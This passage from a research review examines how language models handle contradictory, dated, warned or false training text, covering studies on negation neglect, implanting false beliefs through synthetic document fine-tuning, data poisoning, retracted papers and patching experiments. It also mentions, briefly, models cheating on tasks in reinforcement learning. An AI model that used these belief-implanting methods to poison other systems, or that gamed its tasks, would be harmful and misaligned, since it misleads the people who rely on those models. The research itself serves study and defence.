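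After further fine-tuning, the model could itself report which of two stages an alias came from, with about 80% accuracy. This shows that the information is available to the model, but not that the model uses it when answering ordinary questions. The six sets covered different people and never contradicted each other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave contradictory statements to future work, so a model may be able to identify which of two claims it learned last without favoring that claim.

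### How quickly earlier claims fade

A model may not keep its earlier claims for long once it trains on newer text, which makes the order of training matter more. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) warns that fine-tuning only on new data causes catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of what the model learned from older data. Models pretrained with dates, the paper's remedy, could take in new data with 30 times fewer steps than retraining from scratch, without losing older facts.

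Zhao and Zhu measured forgetting in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-it, using real facts that change, such as the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur. They continued its training on 140 million tokens, which included recent answers in chronological order, dated answers from the whole period and ordinary web text. After this training, the model gave the latest answer to 98% of undated questions, up from 42%. Its accuracy on past years also rose, from 40% to 99%, because the training had repeated the answers for those years.

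For similar facts that the new text left out, the model lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had originally got right. The loss was about the same when the researchers shuffled the new text. Accuracy on a separate test of general facts hardly changed, from 89.0% to 88.9%. The losses therefore fell on facts that resembled the new material, which suggests that the new answers interfered with the old ones, rather than the old ones fading with time.

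None of this shows how quickly a claim loses influence in a large model as training moves on to other subjects. Measuring that would require placing the same contradictory documents at different points in a shuffled pretraining run and testing the model after increasing amounts of unrelated text. Until someone does this, it is unclear how much more influence a document has near the end of pretraining than near the beginning.

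## An invented Olympic medal: training documents that say the claim is false

A date in a document limits a claim to one period, but a careful reader would not believe a claim at all if the document warned that it was false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn from such warnings in training documents. In one case, the documents reported that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and every document included a notice that the story was made up. After training, the models mostly answered questions as if Sheeran had won.

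### Documents wrapped in warnings

The researchers made up six claims, some of them absurd, such as Sheeran's medal or Queen Elizabeth II having written a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they used synthetic document fine-tuning, training a finished model on many generated documents that treat the claim as true. Before and after each document, they added several sentences stating that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. In a stricter version, they also added a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

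The main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters. The researchers trained a separate copy for each claim and asked it 50 questions of four types. Some were open-ended, some asked the model to fill in a gap, and others tested whether it had only learned to repeat the claim. The belief rate is the share of questions that a model answers as if the claim were true.

| What the model had seen | Average belief rate |
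|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
| Training documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| The same warned documents, but only in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Training documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |

The 15.3% shows that the model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claim when it read the documents in a prompt. But when it trained on them, the warnings lowered the belief rate by less than 4 percentage points, and the stricter version with reminders around every sentence did about as badly. The same effect appeared in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model.

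Other labels failed too. The researchers tried four, including one that called the claim fiction and one that gave it a 3% chance of being true. In the smaller Qwen model, the average belief rate rose from 12.0% to more than 97% with every label, whether it appeared only at the start and end of the document or around each relevant sentence.

The ratio of the two rates (88.6 divided by 92.4, or 96%) doesn't measure a warned document's influence relative to an unwarned one, because both rates are close to the maximum. If the training was more than enough to implant the claim, a warning could weaken each document a good deal without changing the result much. Some evidence for this comes from Ivanov, a forum commenter, who points out that the documents with repeated reminders had a weaker effect after fewer training steps. Ivanov also notes that this was the only paper on the subject at the time,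 and expects replications to find somewhat smaller effects.

### Corrections and negated sentences

Two changes to the documents made a large difference. The first was to add what really happened, in this case that Noah Lyles won the race. This lowered the average belief rate to 39.9%, though the rate stayed higher for more plausible claims.

The second approach put the negation inside the sentence. The researchers generated new documents whose own text described the claim as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", instead of adding warnings to a false story. They tested this on two claims and found belief rates of 0% and 7%.

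The 7% came from the claim that Brennan Holloway, a man the researchers invented, works as a dentist. After training on documents that denied this, the model also denied it in open-ended answers, but it still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank. The researchers think the repeated denials linked the name to the profession. When they stopped the model from learning to predict words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

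The documents about a myth differ from the warned documents in more than where the negation appears. A warned document is a detailed false story with a warning attached, while a document about a myth never tells the story as fact. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from putting "not" next to the verb, and it covers only two claims.

In an informal follow-up in *gabeorosan's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gabeorosan reported that a plain denial did little to lower belief in the claim, while attributing the document to a known fiction author or quoting a credible expert who called it false lowered belief considerably. After a reader objected that the test covered only one claim, gabeorosan agreed that the result came largely from differences in phrasing. Any mention of athletics or medals in the label seemed to matter, so the model may have learned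 only to disbelieve that particular fact.

### Why a separate warning does so little

The training objective explains part of this. Let a be the probability that the model gives to Sheeran as the winner in a document with the warning, and b the probability it gives to Sheeran in ordinary text. If every fine-tuning document about the race has the warning and names Sheeran, the average loss on the winner's name is

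L = −ln a.

Training pushes a towards 1, but b does not appear in the formula. A model that names Sheeran only after a warning fits the data perfectly, and so does a model that names Sheeran everywhere. Now suppose that half the documents are ordinary reports that name Lyles. The loss becomes

L = −½ ln a − ½ ln(1 − b),

which is lowest when a is 1 and b is 0. With this mix, the warning is a useful cue, and a model that ignores it pays for doing so. In the experiment nothing of the kind held b down. A denial inside the sentence doesn't have this problem, because the text that the model learns to reproduce is itself the denial.

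The formula doesn't explain why the models ended up with a high b when a low one would have fitted equally well. Mayne and colleagues investigated this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained the smaller Qwen model on the documents with repeated reminders and on answers to 150 questions about the claim. The answers came from the original model, which denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The trained model still denied the claim when asked, and it predicted new documents of the same kind as well as a model trained without the answers. The loss fell from 2.00 to 1.12 in both cases.

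In the second phase, Mayne and colleagues removed the question-and-answer data and continued training on the documents. The belief rate rose quickly. So the model had been able to learn the documents and still reject the claim, but further training moved it away from that solution. They describe this as an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well, with the preferred solution here representing the claim as true. They don't explain where the bias comes from. It was strongest for the most plausible claims.

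The finding in *Negation Neglect* can also be seen as a failure to learn a condition. *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, a forum post, compares it with a method used in reinforcement learning. Developers add a sentence to the prompt permitting the model to cheat on its tasks, then remove the sentence when people use the model. This often reduces cheating afterwards, so models do sometimes tie what they learn to a sentence that precedes it. The post doesn't reconcile the two findings, but it suggests adding training examples that have neither the permission nor the cheating, much like the ordinary reports about Lyles in the second formula.

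### Earlier tests with disclaimers

Mayne and colleagues were following up a result in *Believe It or Not*, which tested the effect of putting a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document before training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One version was a single sentence stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another also listed which parts were false, and a third called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". All of them weakened belief in blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims. The models easily spotted the disclaimers when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy.

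The claim that Sheeran won an Olympic medal is also blatantly false, yet warnings did little to stop the models from learning it. The two studies used different models, and Mayne and colleagues had changed how the documents were generated in ways they thought made claims easier to implant. Either difference could explain why the results disagree.

One variant in *Believe It or Not* did prevent belief. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that gave the false account, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the system prompt at test time, the model no longer showed belief in any category of claim. Placing the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents fully prevented belief only in the blatant falsehoods.

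The researchers' explanation is that training changed the part of the model that plays roles but not its ordinary answers. A simpler possible explanation is that the system prompt already contained the false account, so the model could predict the conversation from it and had less need to store the claim in its weights. Mayne and colleagues report a short experiment, not included in their paper, that supports this. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model to predict only the reply, which was the full document. This prevented all belief in the claim, apparently without any instruction to pretend. The longer disclaimers in *Believe It or Not* also summarized the false account, but they failed. Those disclaimers were at the top of documents, and the results may differ because of whether the model had to learn the summary itself.

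### The objection about Harry Potter

Pretraining corpora are full of novels, satire and reports of discredited theories. If models ignored every label that marks a text as untrue, they would think that Hogwarts is a real school, and they don't. Readers raised this objection soon after the researchers' forum post appeared. One guessed that the effect occurs in fine-tuning but not in pretraining.

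In the replies, one of the researchers answered that many documents plainly describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films. These resemble the documents about a myth more than the warned ones, and they could alone explain why models treat Harry Potter as fiction. The researcher also recalled from memory, in the same forum comment, a result that is not in the paper. When half of the training documents supported a claim and half denied it within their sentences, the belief rate for the more absurd claims ended near 0%. If that is right, it departs from frequency matching, which predicts an even split, probably because earlier training had already given the model evidence against those claims.

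Another comment from the team described a model that labeled a claim as fiction on its own. Kimi K2.5 had trained on documents, without warnings, in which an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning but then dismissed it as fiction, for instance as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The commenter suggested, with low confidence, that a model needs an existing fictional setting in which to place a claim, such as the familiar one for wizards, and that a bare notice that a story is false doesn't provide one. The commenter also suspected that the training in these runs had been too weak.

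The team also suggested that models may have seen too few documents with such notices to learn what the notices imply. Similarly, the random tags used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues affected learning only after the model had seen which tags went with reliable definitions. If the team is right, a corpus that covers many claims, each with documents that carry warnings and plain documents that contradict the claim, could teach a model to heed the warnings. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this and got mixed or negative results.

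Readers also wondered whether the training method caused the result. The researchers had used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Changing the size of this set made little difference, but they had not tried training all the weights or spreading the documents thinly through a pretraining run.

The objection shows that pretrained models can separate much fiction from fact, but not that they use labels to do it. Harry Potter is a poor test because so much text states outright that the character is fictional. A better test would be a false claim that appears in a pretraining corpus only in documents with separate warnings and that no other article denies. The researchers suggest searching the public training data of the OLMo models for such a case, and nobody seems to have found one yet.

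### Retracted papers and an invented disease

Retracted scientific papers are structured much like warned documents, because a journal usually leaves the text online and adds a notice at the top. In rough early tests by Mayne and colleagues, the model sometimes repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, although it could report the retraction when asked about the paper itself. One would expect this if the model had learned the conclusions and the notice separately. But the training data may also have included copies of the paper from before the retraction and news reports about the retraction, and the researchers concluded that they could not separate these influences.

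Larger tests have also found that models often fail to identify retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. The models had no access to the web, and all the papers had been retracted well before the models' training data ended. The models identified only 12% to 18% of the papers as retracted, and their explanations were often wrong.

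The models had still learned some information about the retractions in training. All three identified the same 14 papers as retracted, when chance would produce an overlap of about half a paper. They also made only 28 false claims of retraction in nearly 49,000 answers about other papers when they saw just the title and abstract. The low scores may partly reflect the prompt, which asked the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many replies said only that the text contained no sign of a retraction. Thelwall also didn't ask whether the papers' conclusions were true, so the results don't show that the models believed them. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports one case in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeated an invalidated claim, but a single case can't show whether a retraction notice was in the training data and had no effect.

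Results for medical myths are more mixed. In *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), all four general-purpose models correctly answered that no reliable evidence supports chelation therapy, a treatment for metal poisoning, as a cure for cancer. They also denied that there is evidence of microchips in vaccines. But when asked how vaccines contain microchips, two older models, Alpaca and Flan T5, produced technical-sounding explanations. Across such leading questions, 54% of responses denied the false claim and 31% supported it. Models with open training data also seemed more likely to repeat a false medical claim if a larger share of the relevant documents supported it. Models can evidently retain both a debunked claim and its refutation in their weights, and the wording of the question affects which one they produce.

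A recent hoax appears to be another example. Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and posted papers about it online. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, the papers thanked colleagues at the "Starship Enterprise", and at least one stated that the entire paper was made up. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots still presented the condition as real.

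However, chatbots can search the web, and the text of the pages they find is added to the prompt. The hoax is evidence about training only if the chatbots answered from their weights, and neither report establishes whether they did. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that chatbots that had repeated false claims sometimes gave corrected answers within days, often citing Full Fact's own articles. Retraining is unlikely to explain such fast changes, so these corrections probably came from searches.

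### How to count a debunking article

Estimates of how much text supports a claim usually count articles debunking it as evidence against it. Suppose that 100 documents discuss a rumour: 40 repeat it as fact, 30 deny it in their own sentences, and 30 print the whole rumour with the verdict "False" on a separate line. If all 60 debunking articles count as denials, the rumour's claim share is 40%, and so is its probability under frequency matching. If the last 30 instead affect the model as the warned documents did in fine-tuning, 70 documents support the rumour and its probability is 70%.

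Both figures are extremes. A fact-checking article normally goes on to explain what really happened, and such corrections more than halved the belief rate in the experiment. Pretraining may also have taught models to recognize common formats for verdicts, though nobody has measured this. On this evidence, the safest denial gives the true version and never states the false one as a complete sentence. An article that opens with "Noah Lyles won the 100 metres, and Ed Sheeran did not compete" should strengthen a model's belief in the true version, while one that retells Sheeran's victory at length beneath a warning may strengthen its belief in the rumour.

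## Two universities for one person: whether the model shows doubt

A person who had read two biographies of the same man, each naming a different university, would probably mention the disagreement when asked where he studied. A language model trained on both might hedge by mentioning it too. Or it might only divide its probability between the two universities, or change its answer when the user rewords the question. A user who asks once would not see either sign of doubt.

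If a model matches the frequencies in its training data, there is little reason to expect it to hedge. If every biography names a university without qualification, no training text continues with "sources differ", so the model gives that phrase almost no probability.

### Niels Cavalli's two biographies

Pham and colleagues gave each of 1,000 invented people two conflicting biographies. Niels Cavalli, for example, went to the University of Ukopnwm in one and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. For some people, the biographies disagreed about the employer instead. Another 1,000 people had only one biography each. They continued the pretraining of four models (GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B) on all 3,000 texts. They also trained a matched copy of each model without the second biographies, so that differences between the copies would come from the contradictions.

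Under greedy decoding, the models gave the second biography's answer for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people, a nearly even split that is expected when both answers appear in equal numbers of documents. The probabilities for individual people were less even. In GPT-2 XL, the first university's probability exceeded the second's by only 0.017 on average, because leanings in opposite directions cancelled out. The average absolute gap was 0.27, and it was about 0.36 for two other wordings of the question. If the two universities shared all the probability, a gap of 0.27 would mean about 64% for one and 36% for the other, whereas frequency matching predicts no gap. The model seems to have favoured one university for many of these people, for no systematic reason.

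### Reading the prediction layer by layer

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, and a final step converts that list into a probability for every token. The logit lens is a technique that applies the final step early, after the thirtieth layer for instance, to see what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. Pham and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each of these predictions by its entropy,

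H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens have half each. A 64/36 split still has an entropy of 0.94 bits, so a value near 1 doesn't show that the split is even.

In GPT-2 XL, entropy fell at the same rate in both copies until layer 40. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the copy without contradictions but rose towards 1 in the other, which is about the value two competing names would produce. The other three models followed the same pattern. Pham and colleagues conclude that a model settles on a prediction early and encounters the conflicting information only in the final layers.

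The logit lens may exaggerate how late this happens. It assumes that the middle layers already represent information in the form the final step needs. This is less likely the earlier the layer, so a rival name could be present without showing up. The timing also varies between facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used the same technique on models retrained with false answers to well-known questions. The false answer usually took the lead in the last layers, but it did so as early as layer 9 for a question whose two answers were "zebra" and "okapi".

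### Copying activity from one run into another

The lens can't show whether a layer affects the answer, so researchers test this with activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, save the numbers that a layer produces, and insert them at the same place while the model processes a different prompt. If the answer changes, that layer's activity was enough to change it.

When the model gave the second biography's answer about a person, Pham and colleagues inserted activity from the matched copy, which had not been trained on that biography. They counted a success when the answer changed to the first biography's. They also tried a finer intervention, called JUICE, on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text. JUICE runs the model twice on the same question and amplifies the heads that most support the first biography's answer.

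They repeated both tests with passages about real subjects, taken from a dataset called DynamicQA.

| Model | One layer from the matched copy, invented people | One layer from the matched copy, real subjects | Amplified heads, invented people | Amplified heads, real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
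| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

Every intervention in the table worked less well on the real subjects. Both answers had probably appeared many times in the models' original pretraining data, in many contexts, and fewer heads supported only one of them. The researchers had also created the conflicts in these passages, by substituting a different answer, so this test doesn't use naturally occurring contradictions either. The scoring also differed, since the researchers compared the whole name for real subjects but only the first token for invented people, where it was enough to identify the answer.

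The test with the matched copy can't show that the conflicted model contains both answers, because the inserted activity could have supplied the first one. Amplifying the model's own heads gives better evidence. However, the researchers chose those heads because they supported the first answer, so amplifying them might promote that name even if the model had never linked it to the person.

The most convincing test removes activity without adding anything. Switching off only the heads that specifically supported the second university or employer made the first one appear in 67% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The data contained 25 universities and 32 employers, so a random replacement would rarely have been the right one. The weights had therefore kept both claims for most of the invented people. On real subjects, the same test succeeded in only 20% to 51% of cases.

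Pham and colleagues also looked for a general mechanism that settles conflicts. Patching only the attention heads that mattered for at least half of the people changed 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real subjects. They suggest that each claim has its own retrieval route and that the answer depends on which signal the prompt activates more strongly. But their search was coarse and left out the feed-forward component of each layer, which earlier work has linked to factual recall.

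Hossain and colleagues studied cases where a model named the newer office holder only when the question included a date. They copied the model's activity at the end of the dated question into its run on the undated one. At the best layer, this put the newer holder ahead in 72% to 85% of cases. The same weights produced both runs, so the newer name can't have come from another model. But the researchers had selected these cases because the dated question already favoured the newer holder. In Llama, the best layer was also the last one, where the activity is close to a finished prediction. The high rates therefore add little to what the dated questions had already shown about what the models store.

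The patching results don't locate the conflict precisely either. In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues calculated how a date changed the model's activity on average, then added that change to undated runs. This worked at least as well in an early layer, where patching had almost no effect, as in the layer where patching worked best. In Mistral, it recovered 45% of the newer names in the early layer and 32% in the other. A layer where patching succeeds may simply be where the outcome is easiest to overwrite.

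In *Layer of Truth*, patching activity from an uncorrupted model into the retrained one reversed up to 56.8% of the false answers. The correct answers could have come entirely from the uncorrupted model, so this is weak evidence that the retrained model had kept them. Patching also had less effect when the false answer had a larger lead over the correct one, especially in the larger of the two models tested. Strong retraining may erase the original fact, or the fact may survive but one layer's activity may be too little to restore it. Churina and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities with this method.

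Even if both claims are in the weights, the conflict may be hard to detect from the model's activity. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector to recognize questions that the model would answer with outdated information even though the newer answer was recoverable. Its scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

### Facts that Wikipedia editors dispute

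With invented biographies, researchers choose exactly how the claims disagree. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the edit histories of Wikipedia and Wikidata to study disagreements that models meet in ordinary pretraining. They collected 694 disputable facts by finding words in controversial articles that one editor had changed and another had changed back. They compared these with 2,495 facts whose Wikidata entries had changed over time and 2,500 static facts whose entries had not.

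They drew ten answers to each question from three chat models, grouped the answers by meaning and calculated a score called semantic entropy, which should be higher when the answers vary more.

| Model | Static facts | Changing facts | Disputable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

Disputable facts had higher scores than static ones in Llama-2 and Mistral, but not in Qwen2. The differences are small, and the score depends on more than disagreement. Long answers raise it because the calculation multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Ignorance also raises it, and the models answered only 9% to 13% of the questions about static facts correctly, so much of the variety in their answers probably came from guessing. Marjanović and colleagues found that, for changing facts, semantic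 entropy didn't reflect the number of edits or the popularity of the subject. At most, these results hint that models' probabilities are more divided where their training text disagrees.

All three models were most easily persuaded about static facts, although one might expect divided probabilities to make a model easier to persuade. When the prompt included a passage with a different answer, Llama-2 adopted it for 78% of static facts, 61% of changing facts and 64% of disputable ones. *DYNAMICQA* found no correlation between semantic entropy and how far the passage shifted a model's answers. The number of past edits predicted resistance better, though a statistical model with all the measured factors explained only 14% of the variation. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper that revisits the dataset, still gives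 a fact's changeability as the most consistent sign that a model will resist the prompt.

### Whether inconsistent text makes models rely on the prompt

The questions in *DYNAMICQA* differ in many ways besides how much the training text disagreed. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of inconsistency by training small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each document described three people and had two paragraphs about each, so every fact appeared twice. In some versions of the corpus, the first mention of a fact had a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of being wrong, while the second was always right.

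At the second mention of a fact, a model can either copy the first mention or recall the fact from its weights. If the first mention is wrong with probability p, copying is right with probability 1 − p, so recall is the better choice when its accuracy is greater than 1 − p. In a corpus without errors, recall can never be more accurate than copying. If 1% of first mentions are wrong, recall is better once it is more than 99% accurate.

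When the researchers put a false paragraph about a familiar person in the prompt, a model trained on consistent documents repeated the false value, even though it gave the true value a probability of 0.998 without the paragraph. A model trained with 1% errors also followed the prompt early in training but later switched to the learned value. So contradictions made the models rely less on the prompt, at least for people they had learned about thoroughly.

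The drawback was that by the end of training, the model with 1% errors could read a fact about an unfamiliar person from the prompt only 31.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 84.0% when some people appeared far more often than others, as in real text, presumably because the model still needed the prompt for rare people. Under these conditions, the model relied on its weights for the most common 5% of people and on the prompt for the rarest 5%.

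These errors are very different from Niels Cavalli's two universities. Each wrong value was random, and the paragraph that followed gave the right one, so the corpus clearly favoured one answer. The experiment shows that a model can learn to discount nearby text, but it does not show how a model treats the prompt when its training data was evenly split.

Post-training can also reverse the preference. When the prompt contradicted a learned fact, the base model Pythia-6.9B gave the learned answer 87% of the time and the prompt's answer 5% of the time. After instruction tuning, the figures were 18% and 78%. OLMo-7B's share of learned answers also fell, from 55% to 21%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to tuning data that reward staying faithful to the prompt. How often a chat model sticks to learned answers over the prompt's therefore doesn't reveal much about its pretraining corpus.

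### Doubt in words

There is some direct evidence that base models hedge when hedging is normal for the genre. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compared how often small models used phrases such as "perhaps" or "not sure". English models trained on web text used them in about 4% of responses, whether or not the topic was familiar. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia almost never used them, and described impossible events in the same flat tone as real ones. A model trained on classical Chinese hedged more on familiar topics (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), the opposite of what we would expect if hedging reflected uncertainty.

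Post-training could teach models to say more about their uncertainty, but it also tends to narrow the range of their answers. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a base model spread its probability over many topics, while the post-trained version concentrated on far fewer, when given open-ended prompts such as "Think of a food".

Models' hedges give some indication of whether an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. When a question didn't make clear what it referred to, models sometimes asked for clarification, but those that answered usually did so as if nothing were missing. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a system that marks claims from a model's weights with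 "as far as I know". With a Qwen model, these claims were correct 79.9% of the time when the model wrote that it was confident and 28.3% when it wrote that it was unsure, but 67% of the answers had no such wording.

All of these figures compare hedging with accuracy, so they don't show whether hedges track disagreement in the corpus. A model can be accurate about a disputed fact and wrong about an undisputed one. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the disagreement by using survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers. They post-trained three base models on mixtures that ranged from 0% to 100% of one group's answers, in steps of ten points.

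When the models answered directly, every method amplified the majority, even when the researchers used the full probabilities instead of only the top answer. Preference optimization produced high confidence whatever the mixture. When the models reasoned first, the share of questions on which they sided with a group stayed close to that group's share of the training data. However, the models had to choose a numbered option, so they could not say that people disagree. These findings about opinions also may not apply to facts.

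Models often fail to mention disagreement even when the text they are given contains it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave three recent models contradictory web passages on 100 contentious questions. Just over half of the claims in the models' responses were supported by one passage and contradicted by another. Asking for balance barely helped, and in Qwen3-32B the strongest version of the instruction raised the share of such claims from 53.9% to 55.8%. A carefully qualified claim could have avoided being counted as contradicted, because the scoring accepted a passage as support even if it backed only part of the claim.

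Fine-tuning might make a model's wording reflect its probabilities. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers from a model, measures how well they agree and trains the model to add a matching hedge. If a model gave Niels Cavalli's two universities equal probability, this method should teach it to sound unsure. It would also teach the model to sound unsure about a person absent from its training data, since its guesses would vary too. To tell a user that sources disagree, the model would have to distinguish these cases. No published experiment seems to have trained models on contradictory claims in known proportions, such as 60/40 and 90/10, and then counted how often they mention the dispute.

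## Well-known facts retrained with false answers

A model knows nothing about Niels Cavalli before it trains on two biographies that name different universities for him, so neither university has an advantage. But a pretrained model has already trained on many documents that agree on the capital of France. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina and colleagues took well-known facts like this one and continued the pretraining of such models on mixtures of true statements and text that contradicted them.

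### Paris or Marseille

The researchers started from a published list of general-knowledge questions, removed vague or outdated items by hand, and added questions on mathematics, chemistry and translation. GPT-5 proposed a plausible wrong answer to each question, and a researcher checked it. In the false versions, the capital of France is Marseille, the square root of 49 is 8, and the striped relative of the horse is the okapi. The texts stating these answers came in five styles: social media, news, forum, encyclopedia and academic. The experiments used 52 of the 212 items because training is expensive.

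The models were four versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The false answer appeared in 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the new texts, depending on the run. A full run lasted about 11,600 steps of 1,024 tokens each, or roughly 12 million tokens. That is much smaller than a pretraining corpus, but it comes to about 230,000 tokens per question.

When 10% of the new text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. The rate rose to 27 to 33% when half the text was false, and to above 55% when at least 90% was. The paper's abstract groups everything from 50% to 100% together, although text that was half false had only about half the effect of text that was almost all false. Larger models were not consistently harder to change.

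These figures come from the 2026 revision. The rates in the first version, from 2025, were much higher: 21 to 28% at a tenth, mostly above 60% at half, and 79 to 91% at nine tenths or more. A change in how the researchers scored the answers might explain the difference. In both versions, the rate climbs steeply between a tenth and nine tenths, but the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

The revision also reports that 25 to 35% of answers were ambiguous, meaning they matched neither the true answer nor the false one. This share stayed about the same whatever the mix, and false answers mainly replaced true ones. If conflicting text made models hedge, ambiguous answers should have been most common at the even mix.

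Individual questions tended to switch abruptly, with the true answer at one checkpoint and the false one at the next. The model's answer flips as soon as the false answer becomes slightly more probable than the true one, so an abrupt switch doesn't require a sudden change in the weights. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on false text, the true answer's average lead over the false one in raw score was 0.5 after 100 steps, −4.8 after about 1,160 and −7.3 at the end. About two thirds of that shift happened in the first tenth of training. Some answers had already changed by step 100, or about 2,000 tokens per question, when the largest model's answer to 5 × 6 was 25.

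With an even mix, the average lead fell only to −1.5. This still favours the false answers, even though the models gave more true answers than false ones. Presumably a minority of questions shifted far towards the false answers and pulled the average down.

Churina and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking what hockey players hit, with "ball" as the false alternative to "puck". They report that the model's answer to a fill-in-the-blank prompt switched when only 10% of the text was false, while its answer to the plain question didn't switch until 100% was. But the fill-in-the-blank answer they counted as switched describes a small, hard disc of vulcanized rubber that slides across the ice, which is a puck. And the original model already answered "no" when asked whether the object was a puck. These results are poor evidence that some formats are more vulnerable than others.

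### Why an even mix did not give even odds

If only the new text mattered, an even mix should produce as many false answers as true ones. Leaving out the ambiguous answers, about two in five were false. Earlier training is the obvious reason, since nearly all of it supported the true answer. Let f be the false share of the new text, and let w be the weight of what the model had already learned, relative to the new text. Frequency matching then predicts

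P(false) = f / (1 + w).

A weight of 0.25 predicts 8% false answers when a tenth of the text is false, 40% when half is (f = 0.5), 72% when nine tenths is, and 80% when all of it is. The observed shares, again excluding ambiguous answers, are about 11% for the 3-billion-parameter model when a tenth of the text is false, and at least 73% when nine tenths or more is.

The fit may be a coincidence, because the formula gives a probability for one question, whereas the observed figures are shares of many answers. A model that matched frequencies and was trained on equal numbers of true and false answers would answer every question truthfully under greedy decoding, because any earlier knowledge would make the true answer more likely. But these models gave false answers more than a quarter of the time. Random biases, like those Pham and colleagues found for the two universities, could explain some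 of these false answers.

But if the estimate is roughly right, 12 million new tokens had about four times as much influence as everything the models had learned about these facts in pretraining. The new text came last, which was a large advantage in the experiments on training order.

A model can still give an old answer even when all the new training text contradicts it. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B on false answers for facts it had previously got right on every test prompt. Afterwards, it gave only the new answer for 29.1% of these facts, only the old one for 12.2%, both for 37.2% and neither for 21.4%. The true answer still appeared for about half the facts, though someone who tried a single prompt could easily have missed it.

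### Which facts moved most

In nearly every run, answers changed most on the same few questions, such as which animal runs fastest and what golfers call a score of one under par. The most resistant answers included the word for a doctor who cuts the body and the year of an influenza epidemic that killed about 20 million people. Churina and colleagues conclude that common, concrete facts are easier to overwrite than specialised facts or dates.

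This is surprising, because one would expect a fact that appears in more documents to be harder to overwrite. The evidence is thin, though. "Surgeon" is hardly a specialised word, and the researchers did not count how often each fact appears in training text. Their ranking adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which penalises long answers. A question could therefore look resistant just because its false answer was longer.

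Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, found that fine-tuning on false facts raised a model's error rate less on popular topics than on obscure ones. They paired popular topics with obscure ones from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor, and measured popularity by search frequency and Wikipedia page views. Then they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on texts with one detail altered, such as a founding year. With 200 false samples, the error rate rose by 34.9 percentage points on popular topics and by 53.6 on obscure ones. The gap remained when clean Wikipedia text outnumbered the false samples by 49 to 1 or 99 to 1.

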